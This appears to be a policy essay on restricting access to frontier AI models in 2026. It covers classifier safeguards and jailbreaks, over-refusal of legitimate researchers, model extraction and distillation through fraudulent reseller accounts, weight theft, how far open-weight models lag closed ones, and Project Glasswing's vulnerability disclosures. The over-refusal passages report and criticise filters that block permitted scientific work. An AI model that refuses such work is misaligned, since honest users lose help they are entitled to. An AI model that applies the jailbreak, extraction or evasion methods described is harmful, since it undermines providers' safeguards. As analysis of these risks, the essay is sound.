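Skilled attackers do better than these averages. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. These techniques defeat the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a field. Finding them took substantial effort and automated tools, which a state or a well-funded group could also supply. Such attackers are the most likely to defeat the filter, and they are also among those it most needs to stop. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons.

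### Blocking a subject instead of an intention

Classifiers are well suited to weapons chemistry because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed instructions. Hacking requests are harder to classify because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. The classifiers that Anthropic added for Fable largely avoid this problem by responding to the topic of a request rather than the user's reason for asking.

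This approach can be hard to defeat. Anthropic concluded from internal and external tests that breaking Fable's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the company said testing had found no universal jailbreaks. But the safeguards also limit what honest users can do. Fable performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Opus 4.8, because Opus was answering the requests.

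In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. At launch, the company reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. Because this figure includes justified switches, it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm, averaged over all users.

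Such averages can hide a high refusal rate among the people most likely to be refused. If one request in 1,000 came from a biologist, a classifier could refuse half of all biologists' requests and nobody else's, and still have an average refusal rate of only 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they gave no figure for working scientists. Even if mistaken refusals were spread evenly across users, a person who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal at a rate of 0.05%.

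Anthropic's later changes suggest that its original biology filter was much too broad. In August 2026 the company cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The figure does not show how many researchers the original blocks had affected, or whether any dangerous requests now get through. Fable still refused work in virology and toxicology, so honest specialists in those fields gained little.

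A user refused by mistake also needs a way to get the decision corrected. In the example OpenAI published in May 2026, the notice shown after a request for an exploit was blocked suggested rephrasing the request or applying for vetted access. Rephrasing helps an honest user whose wording led to the refusal, but it also gives an attacker another attempt. An application takes longer, but it gives the provider evidence it can't get from a reworded request.

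### What threat reports can show

Tests measure how a classifier handles attacks that someone has already collected or paid for, while providers' threat reports describe real misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. One operation used a network of fake dating apps to defraud people, and others built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

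These cases prove that a provider can detect some organised misuse and act on it. But Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like or how common it is. They also do not show how many operations went undetected. If the number of cases rises from one report to the next, attackers may have become more active or the provider may have become better at detecting them.

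Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic reported no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models. Effective safeguards could explain this, but there are other possible reasons. Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of August, with an interruption soon after launch, and its classifiers sent many sensitive requests to Opus. Attackers could also use older Claude models, which were involved in the other reported cases. To estimate how much misuse it misses, a provider could hire people to pose as attackers on ordinary accounts, without warning its monitoring staff, and count how many the staff catch. Catching these testers would be weak evidence that the provider could catch attackers with better methods.

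### A release in June and a pause in November

On 22 May 2026, in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview, and gave this as its reason for not releasing such models to the public. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class.

Anthropic could defend both positions because of the new topic classifiers. They made a general release possible, but in those 18 days Anthropic had not learned to tell defenders from attackers. The 2018 question about how to detect malicious use remained largely unanswered.

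By 30 November, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei thought stronger models needed better filters than the company had, and that the resulting delays were costly.

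The required standard rises with a model's abilities because each missed request can do more harm. In the example of 10 million users, the classifier misses five attackers. A provider might accept that if the attackers are writing phishing messages, but not if the model could help them build a weapon. A stricter setting would catch more attackers but also refuse more honest users, the problem Anthropic had tried to reduce in August. To avoid that trade-off, a provider needs a more accurate classifier or better information about who is asking.

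## Can a capability be kept from people who are refused access?

A more accurate classifier would still protect only the model it screens. People a provider refuses can get a similar capability from someone who reconstructs the model from its answers, trains another model on those answers, steals the weights, or independently develops a comparable model and publishes it. A provider can make the first three harder, but it has almost no influence over independent development. Independent development is usually what ends a head start, the time between vetted users getting a capability and everyone else getting a comparable one.

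### Reconstructing a model from its answers

Model extraction copies a model by treating its weights as unknown numbers and each of its answers as an equation. For example, a hosted model might score loan applications by multiplying each of ten facts about the applicant by a weight, adding a constant and reporting the exact total. Such a model has 11 unknowns, so 11 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this and related methods to copy simple models hosted by Amazon and BigML.

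Language models have billions of weights in many layers, which makes the equations far harder to solve. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer. This layer takes a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far and turns it into a score for every possible next token. If the list has 1,024 numbers, every set of scores is a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns, even if each set has 50,000 scores. Someone who collects more than 1,024 full sets can therefore work out how long the list is. They can also use the patterns to recover the layer's weights, apart from an ambiguity that doesn't affect the model's answers.

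Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that extracting the same layer from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. But the last layer alone is not a usable model, and in the largest version of GPT-3 it holds only about 0.35% of the 175 billion weights. The attack also relied on numerical scores that chat websites don't show to users. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to make the attack harder.

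*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other isolated components that researchers had extracted by then, such as hidden prompts and the rule a model uses to pick the next word from the scores. The paper itself is about the theory of copying much simpler models, including a kind that dates back to the 1950s.

### Training a rival on a model's answers

Distillation gets around this difficulty because it copies what a model does without using the model's inner workings. A developer gives a strong model many tasks, keeps the best answers and trains another model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model,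 translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

A model trained on a stronger model's answers acquires only some of its skills, and the developer still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. The new model can learn only from the answers the stronger one gives. If Fable's classifiers pass a hacking request to Opus 4.8, anyone collecting the answers gets examples of Opus 4.8's hacking skill, not Fable's. Restricting Mythos 5 to vetted users also keeps its answers from everyone else. However, general skills such as programming and long-term planning help with hacking too, and anyone can collect examples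 of those from the public models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three wanted skills such as coding, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and used the grades to train its own model by trial and error.

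Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The 24,000 accounts sent an average of fewer than 700 requests each in total, so a limit of 1,000 requests per account per day, like the one in the earlier phishing example, would have done little to slow the laboratories.

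Anthropic found the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It said it was highly confident in its attributions, but outsiders cannot check them because the logs are private. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic has since tightened checks on the types of account that resellers abused most, including those for education and security research, and shares technical evidence with other AI companies.

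On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. US officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July, warning that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. Distillation is itself legal and common worldwide, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

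The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own account. Anthropic and the US government both support limits on chip exports to China, and rapid Chinese progress reflects less badly on that policy if it came from copying. Chinese developers would rather get credit for their own work.

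The number of exchanges is not enough to show how much the copied answers helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of those Anthropic counted, but they could still be valuable, since the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples worth training on. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese laboratories can do.

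Even a modest gain in capability by people who are refused access can defeat the purpose of a restriction. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters found more than 80 papers and patents in which military researchers used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train systems for China's armed forces. Those systems run outside the American companies' control, so the companies cannot monitor them or cut them off.

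### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once and can run it without the provider's classifiers. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access, and sent the weights to those it approved. About a week later, someone posted the files on the anonymous forum 4chan. Once one copy was public, vetting applicants could no longer restrict access. Shevlane had pointed out this weakness in selective disclosure.

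A provider of hosted access never sends the file of model weights to customers, but the file still exists on its own servers and often on those of cloud companies. Because the file is so large, the provider can slow a theft by limiting how fast those servers send data out. Kimi K3, from a Moonshot family of models whose weights are public, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 2.8 terabytes. If the servers can send out no more than 10 megabytes per second, a thief needs more than three days to copy it, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of a stricter security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most capable states. In November 2026, it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, partly for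 security reasons.

The group that got into Mythos Preview in April was using the hosted model and did not have the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out. A developer cannot shut out someone who has stolen the weights. Known cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens, because a state that stole a model would probably keep quiet about it. The state would also have little reason to share the model, so its theft would give the capability to one powerful group, whereas a leak like LLaMA's gives it to everyone.

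### Waiting for someone else to build it

Laboratories in different countries use broadly similar methods, and a capability developed at one tends to appear at others some months later, without anyone having to break the first provider's rules. People whom that provider refused can use the capability as soon as a later developer publishes its weights, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did in 2026.

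Three organisations have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its first public analysis of hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests individual models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and, two months later, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into indexes. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses its general index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses one for hacking.

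| What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Time since a closed model reached the same level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | The best ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
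| Hacking, long attacks on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The lag's rough size is clearer than its trend. In hacking, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has since narrowed. On Epoch's general index, it widened slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. Both lags are short by earlier standards. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

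Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The open models' built-in safeguards barely interfered. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

Much less is public about biology. AISI reports that AI models now outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments, but it does not separately report how far open-weight models lag in these fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that answers everything may still know too little to be dangerous, so this result is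 evidence about safeguards, not ability. The hacking figures can't be used to estimate the lag in biology, because an AI developer can train a model heavily on code and neglect biology.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap between models depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI put it level with one that was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some of them were not public. A developer can report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, and public questions can end up in the training data, so a model may learn the answers instead of the skill.

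Easy tests also hide differences between models. On a set of mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, both so close to the maximum that the test could not show a large gap. On ExploitBench, where models must turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Adding more such mathematics tests to an average would make open models appear closer to the frontier without changing what anyone could do with them.

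Hacking involves several skills. According to Aspen Digital, the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 did well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at half the cost. CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker than both on CAISI's hacking benchmarks, which focus on exploiting flaws. The lag would therefore differ between an attacker who needs to find flaws and one who already has a list of them.

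Converting scores into months is another source of disagreement. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's probability of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and CAISI chooses the values that best fit the observed success rates. It then rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

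CAISI calculates the lag by finding the date when American models had about 800 points. The lag therefore depends on how fast those models were improving as well as on the difference in ability. After a sudden jump at the frontier, an open model can be only a few months behind the closed model it matches and still be far weaker than the best one. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from February, but Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview in April. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat that jump.

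### The first open-weight match for a Mythos model

They repeated at least part of it by November. AISI tracks progress on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

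In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. It was much weaker on ExploitBench, where it achieved full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation might explain the difference. That would make sense if the American models had refused to demonstrate such attacks, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

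Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI reported that it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. The three new simulated networks used in the tests have stronger defences than the old ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one with antivirus software on every machine and no weak login methods. Neither model completed the hardest of the three. Kimi's successful runs cost about $42 each, and it refused no requests.

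AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, so the date when an open model first equalled Mythos Preview can only be inferred. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at these attacks as Mythos Preview, an open model had equalled Mythos Preview by November 2026, about seven months after Anthropic announced it. Measured from the release of Mythos 5 in June, the head start was about five months.

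The match may not extend to every kind of hacking. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, a rare case of a developer restricting one capability in an otherwise open model. But anyone with the weights can try to train the skill back in, and Moonshot could not detect or stop this.

### How much harm does a restriction prevent?

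If an attacker can already do something with other tools, refusing to help prevents little. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They defined marginal risk as the extra harm people could do with an open model, compared with what they could do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. To estimate it, an analyst has to name a specific threat, work out how serious it would be without the model and how well current defences deal with it, and look for evidence that the model makes it worse. They found that most research on misuse had not done all of this.

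By this standard, the case for restricting a capability changes over time. Open-weight models have long been able to write phishing emails, so a provider that refuses to write them mostly inconveniences its own users. But in July 2026, no open-weight model that the two institutes had tested matched the best closed models on ExploitBench, so restricting that skill withheld something attackers could not download.

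OpenAI applied similar reasoning to gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks, tested how dangerous it had become, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. This test is demanding in one respect, because it assumes that attackers will remove the safeguards. That assumption proved correct, as hundreds of versions without safeguards soon appeared.

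Petropoulos and colleagues object that the baseline for the comparison keeps changing and that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the comparison. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's decision. If every developer released a model 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, the danger would be about 2.6 times as great after ten releases, although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Separate decisions can therefore add up to a result that none of the developers would have chosen, which is a reason for a common standard. The objection does not refute the idea of marginal risk, however, since a developer who holds back cannot undo other people's releases.

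The other reply is that delay has value even if everyone gets the capability in the end. Suppose open access to a hacking tool would cause $10 million of damage a month. Restricting it for seven months prevents $70 million of damage, even if defences do not improve. If defenders use that time to repair half the flaws that attackers would have exploited, they also prevent $5 million of damage every month after the restriction ends. Over enough months, most of the benefit comes from those repairs. The benefit is smaller if serious attackers find a substitute in the second month, as Commey's model suggests they might. This estimate also leaves out what honest users lose by waiting.

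### A release that nobody can recall

A developer who restricts a model can still publish it later, but can't undo publication. This matters most when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. The danger can also grow after release. *Beyond the Binary* points out that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it for their own purposes. The site Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed.

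Waiting to release a model openly has value even when the developer thinks the model is probably safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a serious danger will come to light within six months. A developer who waits gives up six months of the benefits of openness, including research that hosted access does not allow, but avoids a 10% chance of a permanent mistake. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how bad the mistake would be and on whether the developer uses the time to test the model, because a danger that nobody looks for will probably remain unknown.

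The argument for controlled access is strongest for the first developer to reach a capability and weakens with each release by others. Once a comparable model is public, keeping another one closed, or being able to withdraw it, does much less to keep the capability from people who are refused access. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 in June, no open-weight model matched it on AISI's ranges, but if Anthropic suspended it today, attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

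## Did restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview help defenders?

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a head start of about seven months with Claude Mythos Preview to repair important software. The project identified tens of thousands of suspected flaws. Far fewer repairs are publicly visible, and nobody has measured how many attacks those repairs prevented.

### Who got the model, and for what

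Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 with 11 named partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic, partners could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and try to break into their own systems. The company promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times Fable 5's launch price. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

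In June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many came from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose these organisations because a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

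Choosing partners this way lets a small number of them protect more people, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. A small hospital benefits without using the model, but only when its suppliers release updates and its staff install them.

### Many findings, few repairs

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. The table shows the results Anthropic published on 22 May.

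| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 75 |

The model correctly identified a flaw in 91% of the checked cases and correctly rated its seriousness in 62%. The 530 reported flaws include some that only the model had assessed, so they are not all among the 1,094.

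The numbers fall at each stage because people have to do the work. A security firm reproduces the flaw, rates its severity again, checks whether a repair already exists and writes a report. The maintainers then design a repair, called a patch, and release it. This took two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public, and much of that time remained. Some had probably released patches without announcing them. The reports were also adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. By November, the 90-day period explained much less. The May figures for all severities come from the company's dashboard, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and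 the November figures come from the dashboard's current version (Anthropic, 2026).

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would be patched, though Anthropic has since removed some reports as duplicates.

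Some of the unpatched reports are probably wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, partly because maintainers had asked for everything at once. The dashboard's figure of 94.2% real flaws applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of all findings. It also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

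A much smaller project suggests that verifying flaws before reporting them helps get them fixed. *Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German AI website KIberblick, describes the site's own AI-assisted search, which reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. The site verified every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These are the site's own figures for a few projects it chose, and a search that verified everything could not have covered 680 projects with the same staff.

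### A dispute over the count

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of repairs, 217, with only 15 added between September and November. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, got this figure by counting the individual findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick compared the two sources and found that the dashboard's 629 includes these 217 along with other flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is therefore the better estimate of patches, though it still depends on Anthropic's own tracking.

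Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, but VulnCheck also treated the ledger's duplicates, about 1,650 of them, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity gives better evidence that others were finding the same flaws. Garrity noticed several patches that predated Anthropic's reports, and described a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that the start-up AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

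Outsiders can check only part of the record. For each finding, the ledger shows a hash, a code computed from the written description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. This proves that the company had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking for trust instead of releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic withheld them on the grounds that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That does not excuse late publication, and by the end of July more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline.

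### Partners fixing their own software

The open-source figures leave out most of what partners did. Anthropic said that by 22 May partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed, and outsiders cannot count those that a company finds and fixes without announcing them.

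Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the most detail. It fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high-severity flaw is not necessarily enough for an attack, because an attacker usually has to break through more than one of Firefox's layers of protection. In 2025 Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, nearly three-quarters of which were found with Mythos Preview.

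This was more than ten times the number that an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped find in Firefox 148. But Mozilla's engineers had also built a better system, which has the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw to discard many false alarms, and they ran many copies in parallel. Mozilla credits both the stronger models and the better system, so the increase cannot be attributed to Mythos Preview alone.

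Mozilla could also fix the flaws the model found. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, working on software they already knew and could release themselves. A volunteer who maintains a library alone might need months to do a fraction of this work. Businesses that used a public model, Opus 4.7, to scan their own code had the same advantage as Mozilla. They patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November.

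### What a head start is worth

A head start prevents an attack only if defenders find a flaw that attackers would have used, the maintainer releases a patch, and users install it, all before attackers get a comparable tool. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not patched.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. We can assume that defenders have a head start of either 6 or 12 months, counted from 7 April. Maintainers patched 532 of the open-source flaws in the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November, or about 3.2 a day. Suppose that this pace stays constant, that all 5,087 reported flaws are real and equally dangerous, that Anthropic reports no more flaws, and that half of the affected computers install each patch in time.

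| Assumed head start | Patches released by the end | Share of the 5,087 flaws | Share of the original exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (to 7 October 2026) | About 545 | 11% | 5% |
| 12 months (to 7 April 2027) | About 1,135 | 22% | 11% |

If only half of the unchecked reports describe real flaws, the shares in the third column rise to 16% and 33%. If maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first, the benefit is larger than either figure suggests. Partners' own repairs would add to it, perhaps by a great deal. But the benefit could also be smaller, because the assumption that half of users install the update is a guess, and old equipment often goes years without updates.

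In this example, doubling the pace of patching for six months helps about as much as doubling the head start. Anthropic could not control how soon a rival would catch up, but money and staff for maintainers could speed up repairs. At launch it gave open-source organisations $4 million, far less than the $100 million of free use, which mostly paid for finding more flaws. In August it added $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and listed patching as one of three purposes.

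A patch can also help attackers at first, because comparing the old code with the new shows them where the flaw was. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late. Those people have less time to update safely as models get better at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

### Would public models have found the same flaws?

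Nobody has compared what defenders did through Glasswing with what they could have done using public models and the same budget, which would be a fair test of the restriction. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

On Epoch's hacking index, which mostly measures exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some early comparisons showed the two models as level because they used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both scored near the maximum. In Anthropic's own experiment on Firefox, its earlier model Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181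 times (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of published high and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But the free credits also led far more people to search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw this way is easier than finding it in a large program, because someone has already picked out the right piece of code.

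Epoch's other example was curl, a data-transfer program that many AI tools had already scanned. Only one of Mythos Preview's five findings there was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. These advantages are valuable when human checking is the slowest step.

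If public models could already find many flaws, defenders without Mythos Preview lost less than one would infer from the headline numbers. Attackers lost more, because they also need a working exploit, and the model had improved most at writing exploits. The restriction may therefore have done more good by denying attackers the model than by giving it to partners. But some attackers had other tools. The security company Forescout (2026) cites a May report in which Google described what it believed was the first real attack to use an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

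### The people left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, and that security vendors, researchers and operators of essential services were urgently seeking it. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, around a thousand times as many as it had given access.

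Some critics doubted Anthropic's reason for restricting access. A security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) called the company's warnings hype that would help it corner the market. Willison, a programmer without access, accepted that the announcement was good publicity, but he thought the danger was credible and that restricting access to give trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

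Governments outside the United States were in a similar position to smaller firms. All 11 partners named in April are headquartered in the US, and other countries had to wait for Anthropic to choose them. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the reported entrants in June. Governments still outside the project had to rely on patches from suppliers inside it.

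Open-source maintainers had almost the opposite complaint, since reports of flaws reached them whether or not they had the model. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. Of the first 34, curl decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had nine left to assess. Because of the number of reports from all sources, curl has accepted those of low or medium severity only in public since late October.

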